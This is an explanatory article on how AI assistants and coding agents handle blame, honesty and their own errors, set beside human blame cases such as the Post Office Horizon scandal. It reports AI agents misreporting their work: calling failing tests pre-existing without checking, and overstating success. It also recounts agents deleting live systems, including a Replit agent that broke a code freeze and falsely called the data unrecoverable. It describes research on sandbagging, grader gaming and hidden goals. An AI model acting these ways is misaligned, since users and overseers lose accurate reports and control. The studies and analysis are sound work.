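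Except on recent events, models seem more likely to let a user's error pass than to invent one. *RPCBench* (2026) tested 11 models on requests for recommendations and found that they wrongly criticised only 24 of 4,400 valid requests but missed about half of the faulty ones. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) shows that models often fail to correct a premise they know to be false during a routine task. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), Gemini and two open models often noted in their reasoning that a document conflicted with what they knew, but left this out of their explanation to the user.

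### Settling a disagreement

An assistant should change its position in response to evidence, not insistence. If the user objects, it should check its answer again, taking as much reasoning as it needs. If the user then repeats the same objection more angrily, the anger shows how they feel but adds no evidence that the answer is wrong.

The user's first-hand observations, such as what the screen shows or today's date, are strong evidence. The assistant can accept them without also accepting the user's guess about the cause.

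An assistant should give less weight to what it remembers when the facts about a subject change quickly. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a system that sometimes chose a stale memory over a current database.

If the disagreement continues, the assistant can propose a test and state in advance what each result would mean:

> Could you paste `docker compose version` exactly as written? If it prints an error, I may be wrong about the space on your machine. If it prints a version number, the spelling works, and we can look at what happened the first time.

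The user is more likely to accept the result of a test because the assistant has agreed beforehand what would count against its claim. In the dispute about the year, turning on search would have been such a test.

When there is no quick test, or the user doesn't want one, the assistant can state its disagreement once, with its reason, and leave a harmless choice to the user. "The project's documentation gives a different setting, but I'll use yours" is honest and doesn't delay the work. If the step could delete data, the assistant should explain the risk and ask for confirmation before continuing.

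### Telling a user that the mistake is theirs

Suppose the user pastes the terminal text and it shows a hyphen. The assistant now has good evidence that the command it gave was not the one the user ran. It can reply:

> The terminal shows `docker-compose` with a hyphen, but the command I gave, `docker compose up`, has a space. The hyphen was standard for years and many tutorials still use it, so it's easy to type from habit. I'd try it with the space before changing anything else.

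The reply names the step that went wrong and doesn't describe the user as careless. "You typed it wrong" would also be true, but it doesn't identify the wrong character, and people tend to react badly to machines that blame them. Explaining why the mistake was easy to make helps the user recognise it next time. The explanation has to be true, so if the assistant has no idea why the user made the mistake, it should leave the explanation out.

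If the assistant says "We got the command mixed up" to be polite, it accepts part of the blame for a mistake it didn't make, and the user may wonder whether the first message had a hyphen after all. The assistant should share the blame only if it contributed to the mistake, for example by listing both spellings without saying which one is current.

The assistant also shouldn't suggest a typing error before it has seen what the user typed. "Are you sure you copied it correctly?" is an accusation if the assistant's command is just as likely to be wrong. "Could you paste the whole line, including the command?" gets the same information without assuming who made the mistake.

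### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. This comparison uses the constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026 and the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. Both companies revise these documents, so later versions may differ.

Anthropic's constitution and the Model Spec largely agree on flattery. The constitution tells Claude not to flatter or be sycophantic, and rules out even the white lies that many people consider harmless. Apologizing for a correct command to calm an annoyed user would seem to count as a white lie. The Model Spec tells the assistant to help users without flattering them or always agreeing with them. It says the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question, and the assistant shouldn't change its stance just to agree.

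Under the constitution, Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", and should point out when a plan seems mistaken while respecting the person's right to decide. The Model Spec also calls for polite pushback that leaves the final decision to the user. Codex's six silent replies in Parikh's test do not meet that standard.

The constitution asks Claude to take ownership of its mistakes without excessive anxiety or self-criticism, which argues against both hiding an error and apologising at length. The Model Spec's honesty rules apply to withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding, so an assistant that knew it had given the wrong command shouldn't silently replace it.

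General rules about honesty may not prevent a dispute like Karpathy's, because a model that has misjudged the date can sincerely accuse a user of lying. A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* didn't recall a passage about this in Claude's constitution and suggested that developers write one. The passage would explain to the model that its knowledge will be months out of date, and that search results will surprise it as much as they would surprise a person cut off from the news for those months.

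## Reporting failures when the assistant acts on its own

Suppose the user stops typing commands and asks a coding agent to replace `docker-compose` with `docker compose` throughout a project. The agent edits four scripts and runs the project's tests, and one fails. It reports, "All scripts updated. One test fails, but the failure is unrelated to my changes." The user has seen neither the edits nor the error message, so they know only what the agent reports. This reverses the situation in a chat, where the assistant knows only what the user pastes.

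In its remark about the failing test, the agent attributes the failure to older code. If that is wrong, the agent has shifted its own fault onto whoever wrote that code, who may well be the user. The mistake can also outlast the conversation. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, point out that developers often hand over a task and come back to a report, and that the next agent on the project may rely on the same report.

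### Blaming a failing test on older code

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FEATUREARC*, measured how often agents check such a claim before making it. They took 73 features from the histories of open-source projects and split each into 2 to 10 stages, following the order the original developers extended it. Ten agents then built the features stage by stage, on top of their own earlier code. Hidden tests checked every stage, but the agents never learned the results and could rely only on their own tests.

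Of the 2,630 stages, 367 ended with the agent's last test failing. In 321 of these, the agent said that the failure was unrelated to its work or predated it. It had run the same test on the code from the start of the stage in only 23 of those 321.

Some of the other 298 dismissals may have been right. Of the stages that ended on a failing self-test, 45 per cent still passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, not far below the 53 per cent for stages that ended on a passing one. An agent's own test can be badly written or fail for reasons unrelated to the new feature. But the 45 per cent figure doesn't show that the failures existed before the agent's changes, because an agent can get the new feature right and break something else. The agents were at fault for stating a cause they had not checked.

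A "pre-existing" failure can also be the agent's own, because from the second stage on, the starting code included the agent's earlier work. Wang and colleagues traced 73 per cent of the failures in later stages at least partly to defects that the agent had left in earlier ones. In 95 per cent of the stages that followed a failed stage, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those.

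These unnoticed errors add up. The agents passed 63 per cent of first stages but completed only 28.5 per cent of whole features. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of them, completed 49 per cent.

Three language models labelled what the agents had claimed and checked, and the first author agreed with them on 41 of 44 dismissals in a blind review. One of the three, Hunyuan 4 Preview, was also among the agents tested and comes from Tencent, where most of the researchers work. Even so, the labels were not very favorable to Hunyuan, which dismissed 44 of its 46 final test failures and had checked 5 of them.

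### What developers object to

In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues analysed, the agent had misreported its own work in 22.6 per cent of the episodes in which a developer objected, usually by claiming success too early. Misreporting was about twice as common as misdiagnosis. In one session, a developer asked an agent to confirm item by item that a task was complete, and the agent reported that all ten parts were in place. When the developer tried the feature, it failed because the database lacked a required column.

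Objections per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. But the share of objections about misreporting grew, as the share about faulty code and wrong diagnoses shrank. Tang and colleagues suggest that developers of AI models can reward working code more easily than honest reports, because a test can measure whether code works.

Only 9.3 per cent of the episodes ended with a fix that was visible in the log. In 91.5 per cent of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in most of the rest the developer took over. The 91.5 per cent figure is high partly because the study only included problems that a developer had raised. Still, developers caught many of the problems in these sessions by checking the agent's work themselves.

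### What agents get wrong in their reports

For their November 2026 study, Yang and colleagues took the misreporting episodes that Tang's team had collected and kept those in which the agent later admitted making a false or unsupported claim. They sorted 339 such claims into four types. Some claims belong to more than one type, so the percentages add up to slightly more than 100.

| What the agent did | Share of claims | Example |
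|---|---|---|
| Overstated what the work achieved | 69% | It tested a plugin with a simulated program and reported that it should start normally. The plugin hung when the user ran it. |
| Misreported what it had observed | 13% | It reported "All clean" after hiding most of a code checker's output. The remaining line showed only that the checker had run. |
| Gave an unsupported technical explanation | 12% | It blamed one audio component for a silent player without testing that component separately. |
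| Credited evidence to the wrong thing | 8% | It reported a new version as "deployed and healthy" on the basis of a health check of the old version. |

Most of these agents had done real work. One merged two sets of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong repository, so the contribution it was supposed to repair remained broken. Someone who checked only whether the tests had passed would have accepted the report.

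Admitted errors can't show how common the problem is, because nobody challenges most reports. Yang and colleagues therefore drew a separate random sample of 435 reports and compared them with the logs. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37 per cent), and three or more in 57. The 37 per cent is compatible with Tang and colleagues' 22.6 per cent, which is a share of objections, not of reports. The sessions came from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, so the rate in private companies may differ.

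The main harm to users from these errors is lost time. After a challenge, sorting out the problem took a median of three more user messages and nearly six minutes of recorded agent activity. A few long cases raised the averages to 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, which runs a platform for writing and hosting software. Lemkin had imposed a freeze, meaning that nothing on the live system should change. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, along with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

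When Lemkin questioned it, the agent admitted that it had run commands without permission. "This was a catastrophic failure on my part," it wrote, adding that it had destroyed months of work in seconds. In Lemkin's account, which LatestLY quotes, the agent also claimed that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work.

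Lemkin tried the rollback, and it worked. The Stack quotes what appears to be Replit's description of the feature, which lists database changes as part of a rollback. Fortune reports that Lemkin restored the data manually, whereas the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes an article that credits Replit with the recovery. Either way, the data was recoverable when the agent declared it lost.

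The agent correctly admitted fault but was wrong about the damage, and Lemkin needed accurate information about the damage more urgently than an admission. A user who believed the agent might have spent weeks collecting the records again. The dramatic apology may have made the false statement more convincing, since people seldom expect someone to exaggerate their own failure.

Lemkin called the statement about the rollback a lie, but Fortune leaves open whether the agent didn't know what the function could do. The agent also said it had panicked when its queries came back empty. A log can show the empty results and the deletion that followed, but not that the agent panicked. A list of the commands that ran is more useful to a user than the agent's account of its motives.

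Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones, improve rollbacks and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to NDTV, he also said users could restore a backup with one click. Separating the databases should prevent similar deletions, but it would not stop an agent from giving wrong information about recovery. Before calling data lost, an agent should read the recovery tools' documentation or, if safe, try restoring a copy. Lemkin later told Fortune that the lesson was to challenge such statements.

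### Running the test on the old code

The agent in the Docker project can check whether the test was already failing before its edits by running it on the earlier code. Programmers call this a baseline run. Most software projects use a version control system such as Git, which keeps earlier versions of the code. The agent can open the old version in a separate folder and run only the failing test there, leaving its edits untouched.

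| Result on the old code | Result on the new code | What the agent can report |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | My changes probably caused the failure. |
| Fails | Fails with the same error | The test was failing before my changes. |
| Fails | Fails with a different error | The test was already failing, but my changes may have added a problem. |
| Won't run | Fails | I don't know whether the failure is old. |

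Some tests pass and fail at random, so the agent may need to repeat the run a few times. If it has been working on the project for several days, it should test the code from before its first edit rather than the code from before the latest request. Otherwise it may report its own earlier mistake as somebody else's.

Wang and colleagues did not test whether requiring baseline runs makes agents' reports more accurate. But a baseline run is a good way to tell whether the agent's edits caused a failure, because it compares two versions of the project that differ only in those edits, and it usually takes just one extra command. If a baseline run would take hours, the agent can report the failure and add that it doesn't know whether the failure existed before its edits.

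### Comparing the report with the log

The agent's commands and their output usually remain in a log, so a second program can compare the agent's report with what happened. Yang and colleagues built one called FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to divide a report into separate claims and search the log for evidence for each. They instructed the model to look for the four types of error in the table above.

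For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same reports and logs but simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims. Across 2,356 claims, it found 60 per cent of the unfaithful ones, and 79 per cent of its warnings were right, compared with 87 per cent and 91 per cent for FaithDetector. A team that already uses one model to review another's work could therefore catch many more unfaithful claims by asking it to check each claim in turn.

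FaithDetector can also be too strict. It flagged one agent's claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent had not listed the folder afterwards. The command normally creates that file, and the researchers accepted the claim. Yang and colleagues also warn that if developers train agents to satisfy an imperfect detector, the agents may learn to evade it instead of reporting accurately.

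An agent can make its claims easier to check by putting the evidence next to them. If the agent that reported "All clean" had also printed the line it relied on, the user could have seen that the line gave only the number of files checked. Yang and colleagues recommend that a claim of success name the version it applies to, the test conditions and whatever remains unchecked. They haven't tested whether this changes what users decide.

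### Separating what was done from what was checked

A fixed format can force an agent to address these points. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed. For example, an attachment was missing or a test program had crashed. Each model replied to the user under three sets of instructions, and people rated the 3,600 replies.

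| Instructions to the model | Falsely claimed success | Invented details | Gave a useful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Also disclose limits and make no unsupported claims | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| Fill in four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

The difference between the last two rows is large, but the four fields came with their own wording and rules, so the experiment can't show which part helped. And because every task contained a failure, a format that made agents hedge about successful work would have done equally well.

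Pressure from the user explains many of the false claims. In the first three models that Zhu and colleagues tested, the rate of false claims under the basic instructions was 85 per cent when the user demanded a choice between fixed options and close to zero when the user asked neutrally. The format may therefore have fewer false claims to correct in ordinary use.

Rocchia (2026) found in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* that a separate field for unfinished work had much less effect. Rocchia gave 100 logs to the model gpt-5.6-sol. In each log, an agent had sent a database query and never received the result, but an earlier, narrower query had returned figures that looked like an answer. The model had to answer the user's question and add a structured record with a field for anything still unresolved.

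In 71 of the 100 records, the model wrote that nothing was open. When Rocchia repeated the experiment, no record mentioned the missing result unless the answer above it did. Yet the model could recognise the problem when asked directly whether any call had left data missing. In a preliminary check, it correctly answered yes for all 110 logs, though the check included no logs without missing data.

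Adding "Be honest in your response" to the request, without any record, reduced the share of answers that omitted the problem from 73% to 9%. Most of the remaining answers mentioned the problem as a caveat but still gave the outdated figures.

The two experiments' results probably differ because Zhu and colleagues' models saw an explicit failure message, whereas Rocchia's logs contained no message that the query had failed. Zhu and colleagues also asked for evidence, while Rocchia's model could satisfy the format by declaring that nothing was open. Rocchia tested only one model in one situation, using a format from a tool that Rocchia had written. Still, the result is a good reason not to accept an agent's statement of "no open issues" without checking it. Rocchia suggests checking it against the log, where a program can easily find a query without a result.

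For the Docker project, a report with separate statements could read:

> I replaced `docker-compose` with `docker compose` in four scripts. The containers start on this machine, and 41 of the 42 tests pass. The backup test fails, with the same error as on the code from before my edits. I haven't run the deployment script, because it would change the live server.

The user can now see which claims are based on a test and which part of the work to try carefully. The agent doesn't hedge about the four scripts, because it knows it edited them. If it later discovers it missed one, it should correct that detail and leave the rest of the report unchanged.

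### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to report their own failures honestly. After answering, the model is asked for a confession, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one and notes anything it was unsure about. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the score for the answer. So a model that cheats on a task and admits it keeps its reward for the task and earns another for the admission.

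In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote sentences of other lengths and put "(12)" or "(18)" after them, apparently to fool the grader. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is a share of all answers, including those that followed instructions, so the share of violations that the model failed to confess could be considerably higher.

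The training also held up when OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge that couldn't count words well. The model learned to trick the judge with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its violations. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that this happened because honesty is the easier way to earn the reward. A model that has cheated can point to the evidence, while a convincing denial takes more work. That argument is weaker if a model can predict which denials a judge will accept.

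Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say it had broken an instruction and less likely to say it was unsure. When it had behaved well, training changed little. Results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not its reason, which was to avoid a score that would have prevented its release.

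The researchers also tested whether confessions help a second model detect what influenced an answer. In many cases, the second model did better when it read the original model's step-by-step reasoning instead. Barak and colleagues point out that a model may confess honestly to the problems it is asked about but not to those nobody thought to include.

Other researchers have used example conversations to train models to make similar admissions. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li et al. (2026) report that their trained models revealed hidden goals under questioning with a score of 0.98, where 1 means no misses or false alarms. The untrained model lied and scored 0. However, in the training conversations, the model gives a false answer half the time and then admits it, and Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that models trained this way made more factual mistakes on similar questions. A product team that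 adopted the method would have to check that it had not made the model's answers less accurate.

Confession training would probably not have helped with the failing test in the Docker project. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from genuine confusion, for example when the model had not realised it had made a mistake. An agent that believes a failure existed before its changes would not know to confess, but it can check that belief by running the test on the earlier code.

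## Keeping blame accurate at work and in court

A manager, a customer or a court may have to decide who was to blame for a failure long after the conversation with the assistant has ended. They usually weren't there, and some of them have money or a reputation at stake. A Docker user who wrongly blames themselves loses an afternoon, but someone wrongly blamed at work can lose their job, and in the British Post Office case people went to prison.

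### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who work with automated systems can absorb the blame in a similar way, except that they protect the technology. The press, the public or a court holds the nearest human responsible for something that person had little control over. This can happen without anyone intending it.

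One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Two workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve jammed open and more water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the readings the operators relied on were misleading. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

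Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. Elish grants that the operators made the accident worse. But the clogged pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, and the managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down. The designers had built a control room where operators couldn't see what was wrong.

The idea depends on how much control the operator had, and "control" can mean either the power to act or the information needed to act well. The operators at Three Mile Island could switch off the pumps but lacked the information to know that they shouldn't. Similarly, someone who pastes in an assistant's command has complete control of the keyboard but often has no way to tell that the command is out of date.

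Elish chose famous accidents, which can show that moral crumple zones exist but not how common they are. In several experiments on imagined failures, people blamed the machine more than the human. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study by Shank and DeSanti based on publicised AI failures. When a story described a moral violation, readers judged the AI to be more in the wrong, but not its users, programmers or the organisation behind it. A company can therefore escape blame whether people blame the user or the machine.

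The term can also be used to excuse real carelessness, though a careless operator can still receive blame that belongs partly to someone else. Elish's article opens with a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Federal investigators later found that the driver had been looking at a phone, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The investigators also criticised Uber's safety procedures.

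### The AWS outage

In February 2026, the Financial Times and Amazon gave competing accounts of an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud unit. According to the newspaper's *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system in mid-December 2025. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and customers could not use the system for 13 hours. The report relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter.

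Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It said that the outage had affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it. It also said that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. In statements quoted in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the company called AI's involvement a coincidence and said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

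Hart (2026), in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*, reports a detail that connects the two accounts. Kiro's changes normally need approval from two people, but Kiro had its operator's permissions, and a human error had given it more access than expected.

The newspaper's account explains why the environment was deleted, and Amazon's explains why nothing prevented it. On these facts, the outage required both Kiro's plan to delete the environment and the wrong permissions. With the right permissions, two people would probably have had to approve the plan, and one of them might have objected to the deletion. If Kiro had proposed a small edit instead, the extra access would probably have done no harm that day.

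Amazon is right that the permissions would have let any tool cause this kind of outage. But AI may still have contributed to this one, since an engineer with the same access might have chosen a less drastic repair.

"User error" also describes the human side too narrowly. CRN reported that, after the outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The engineers who set up the permissions had evidently worked without a safeguard that the company could have required earlier. In March, Amazon described a separate incident on its shopping site more precisely, saying that its systems had allowed a user error "to have broader impact than it should have".

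That second dispute also shows how a listed cause can disappear from a record. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, writes that an internal Amazon document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. CNBC reported that someone deleted the reference before the meeting about the incidents. Amazon maintains that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that AI did not cause it. The deletion may therefore have been a correction, but outsiders can't tell.

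Both sides had reasons to favour their own version. Amazon sells Kiro and employs the engineers, who can't easily contradict it in public. The Financial Times's sources were anonymous, and some employees had doubts about Amazon's push to use AI coding tools. The newspaper reported at least two outages, but Amazon called the claim of a second one "entirely false", according to Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*. Amazon's postmortem, its written analysis of the failure, was internal.

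Some people take the blame without any pressure from an employer. Nolan describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website. Because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation misidentified what was safe to delete and erased the live system, including a database with years of course material. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS and wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and removed checks that should have prevented the deletion. His account is probably fair, but it doesn't settle whether the agent should have asked before deleting a live database.

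### Complaints that turned out to be right

In March 2026, some users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Users can't easily tell whether the product has changed or their own instructions are poor. In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes the company had made.

| Change | Introduced | What went wrong | Reversed or fixed |
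|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, to reduce delays | March 4 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | April 7 |
| Clearing old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | March 26 | A bug kept deleting it on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive | April 10 |
| An instruction to write shorter replies | April 16 | Coding quality fell, by 3 per cent on one test | April 20 |

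Anthropic had announced the first change inside the product, and users could undo it. The second was a bug that had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of testing. The company needed more than a week to confirm the cause.

The faults were hard to confirm because each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like ordinary variation. Anthropic's staff and tests didn't reproduce the faults at first, partly because two unrelated experiments interfered. An engineer who tried to repeat a user's problem and failed could reasonably have concluded that the user was mistaken.

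The contrast with Amazon is informative but not quite fair, because Anthropic was explaining a decline that many customers had noticed, while Amazon was answering a newspaper about one outage. No outsider checked Anthropic's account, either. Still, it gives the affected models and the dates each change began and ended, so users can compare it with their own experience. Someone who saw the model start forgetting things during a session on March 30 has good reason to stop blaming their prompts. Anthropic said it was able to find the faults because users had sent feedback or posted reproducible examples.

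### How colleagues judge people who use AI

People may also think less of a colleague for using AI even when nothing has gone wrong. *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with more than 4,400 people. Participants expected others to see them as lazier and less competent if they used AI at work. People who read about employees did rate those who used AI lower than those who got other help or none. The penalty shrank when AI was clearly useful for the job.

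In an experiment described in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), 1,026 engineers reviewed the same piece of code. Those who believed its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9 per cent lower, though they thought the code was just as good. The penalty was larger for women (13 per cent) than for men (6 per cent).

These experiments tested reputation, not blame for failures, but they suggest how blame could become less accurate. An employee who expects a penalty for using AI has a reason not to mention it. If the work later fails, the file contains only the employee's name, and a manager will naturally attribute the assistant's error to the employee.

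### Horizon: shortfalls that didn't exist

The Post Office scandal in the United Kingdom shows how badly blame can be misplaced when an institution insists that its software is right. The Horizon software, which did not use AI, kept the accounts of post office branches. Independent postmasters ran most of these branches under contract. A company that became part of Fujitsu built Horizon, and the Post Office began introducing it in about September 1999.

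Bugs in the Post Office's Horizon software sometimes made money appear to be missing from a branch when none was. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the launch that Horizon could produce false losses and gains, and a number of Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that it could. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". It held postmasters liable for the apparent losses and used Horizon's figures to prosecute some of them for theft, false accounting or fraud.

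About 1,000 people were convicted across the UK using Horizon evidence, and about 50 to 60 more were prosecuted but not convicted. About 10,000 people are eligible claimants under the compensation schemes. Families attribute 13 suicides to the scandal. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry could not establish the cause of each death but considers the connection a real possibility.

Postmasters had tried to report the problem. Jacqueline McDonald, who ran a branch in Oxfordshire, called the helpdesk 256 times about transactions and balancing before auditors arrived. She says she got no meaningful help. Martin Griffiths, a postmaster in Ellesmere Port, also asked the helpdesk for help, and his family say it made him feel that he was the only one with such problems. Many other postmasters made the same complaint.

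Postmasters who called the helpdesk needed to know whether other branches had the same problem. In Kelley's theory of attribution, that information is one of the main clues to a cause, and here it would have pointed to the software. A postmaster who believed that no other branch was affected had only two obvious explanations left, their own mistakes or theft by their staff. Someone using a chat assistant alone is in a similar position, not knowing whether other users have the same problem.

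The courts then gave defendants another reason to confess, because a theft conviction was likely to mean prison, while a guilty plea to false accounting might not. Lawyers therefore probably advised many defendants to plead guilty to the lesser charge. McDonald eventually admitted both offences and still received an 18-month sentence. Janine Powell, a postmistress in Devon, refused to plead guilty to something she hadn't done and also received 18 months. The Court of Appeal quashed both women's convictions in 2021.

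Courts in England and Wales also presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. This puts defendants in a difficult position, because the company that made or runs the system usually has any evidence of a fault. The UK government asked for views on the presumption in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

Horizon differs from a chat assistant because it kept accounts rather than giving advice, and because the Post Office could prosecute the people it accused. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry also accepts that some shortfalls were real. But postmasters had been complaining almost since the launch, and the Post Office treated each complaint as evidence about the caller when it was evidence about the software.

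### Jurors and an AI that can't be sued

Under American law, an AI system can't be a defendant, so jurors who blame it have to assign its share of the fault to someone else. Nguyen and colleagues tested who gets that share by asking 199 people in the United States to act as mock jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases. In one, a restaurant owner asked an AI to fix a slow website. The AI deleted old files without asking, and most of them belonged to a neighbour who shared the server.

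The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the company that developed and deployed it. Of the 190 whose answers passed the checks for both cases, 69 (36 per cent) assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault among the other three.

The amount of blame that shifted from the AI to the user or the victim depends on the comparison. The table shows one juror's answers in a case about a leaked manuscript.

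| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| If the company took over the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| If the other shares grew in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The juror's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Blame moved to the user or the victim in 71 of 97 such answers (73 per cent) if we assume the company should take over the AI's whole share, and in 26 of 95 (27 per cent) if we assume the other shares should simply grow in proportion. This juror's second answer counts under both assumptions, because the user and the victim each received more blame than either assumption allows.

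Many American states reduce a victim's damages by the victim's share of the fault. A victim who bears 10 per cent of the fault for a $100,000 loss can recover $90,000, and one who bears 25 per cent can recover $75,000. Under a stricter rule called contributory negligence, a victim with any fault recovers nothing.

The 73 per cent figure depends on the assumption that the company ought to answer for its AI. Nguyen and colleagues mention two legal arguments for this. Employers generally answer for harm that their employees cause at work, and manufacturers can be liable for defective products even if they weren't careless. From December 9, 2026, new European Union rules will apply the second principle to software, including AI. The mock jurors hadn't heard either argument. No comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI still an option, so some jurors may simply have changed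 their minds. The jurors also answered alone, whereas a real jury deliberates.

People can also blame a person more for an error when an AI got the answer right. In a randomised study in the journal NEJM AI, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed or cancer. In the brain-bleed version, 56 per cent sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, compared with 73 per cent when an AI had detected the bleed and the radiologist had overruled it. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50 per cent sided with the patient, which was not significantly different from the result without AI.

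In the bleed case, telling jurors how often the AI's warnings were wrong removed the extra blame, and the share siding with the patient fell from 73 to 49 per cent. An assistant that attaches a warning to every command would create the same problem for its user. After a failure, the log would contain a warning the user had ignored, and a manager might not realise that hundreds of other warnings had come to nothing.

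### Does an assistant's admission bind its maker?

In the Canadian case Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), the airline was held liable for what its chatbot told a customer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. But the airline's policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, ruled out applying after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

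Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right information on the linked page. The tribunal answered that customers have no reason to think one part of a company's website is more accurate than another. It awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

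The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerns information that a customer relied on before buying. When an assistant writes "that was my mistake" after a failure, the statement could serve only as evidence of what went wrong. An employee's informal admission can count against the employer, who may still dispute it, but courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's admission would be treated the same way. Some places also keep apologies out of evidence. British Columbia has had such a law since 2006, though legislators wrote it with people in mind.

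An assistant's admission of fault is weak evidence, because models often apologise for correct answers. Even a true admission would establish only fault, not liability.

A company may still prefer an assistant that doesn't admit product faults. Denials could help it avoid refunds and bad publicity, and a single line in the assistant's instructions might be enough to produce them. But a ban on admissions offers little legal protection, because the conversation contains the wrong command whether or not the assistant apologises for it. The company would also lose information. If Claude had persuaded users in March 2026 that their prompts were the problem, fewer would have sent the reports that helped Anthropic find its bugs.

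An honest assistant may not know about a product fault either. It usually can't see what its maker changed last week. If a user complains that it has become forgetful, it can say so and help them report it:

> I can't see recent changes to this product, so I can't rule out a fault on our side. If the same request worked last week, could you send both results with the feedback command?

### Who proposed, approved and ran each step

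An assistant can make later judgements of blame more accurate by keeping a dated record of its work. Suppose the coding agent from the Docker project has replaced the old hyphenated spelling in the scripts, and the user now lets it run the deployment script on the live server. That server has only Docker's standalone version, which needs the hyphen.

| Time | Step | Proposed by | Approved by | Run by | Result |
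|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Replace the hyphen with a space in four scripts | User | User | Agent | Containers start on the user's laptop |
| 14:31 | Run the deployment script on the live server | Agent | User | Agent | The script stops the site and can't restart it |
| 14:52 | Restore the old script and run it | User | User | User | The site works again |

A manager could summarise this as "user error: developer approved a faulty deployment". The agent's maker might prefer that version too. "An AI agent took down the site" would be just as selective. A neutral incident report describes what each party did and leaves out judgements of character:

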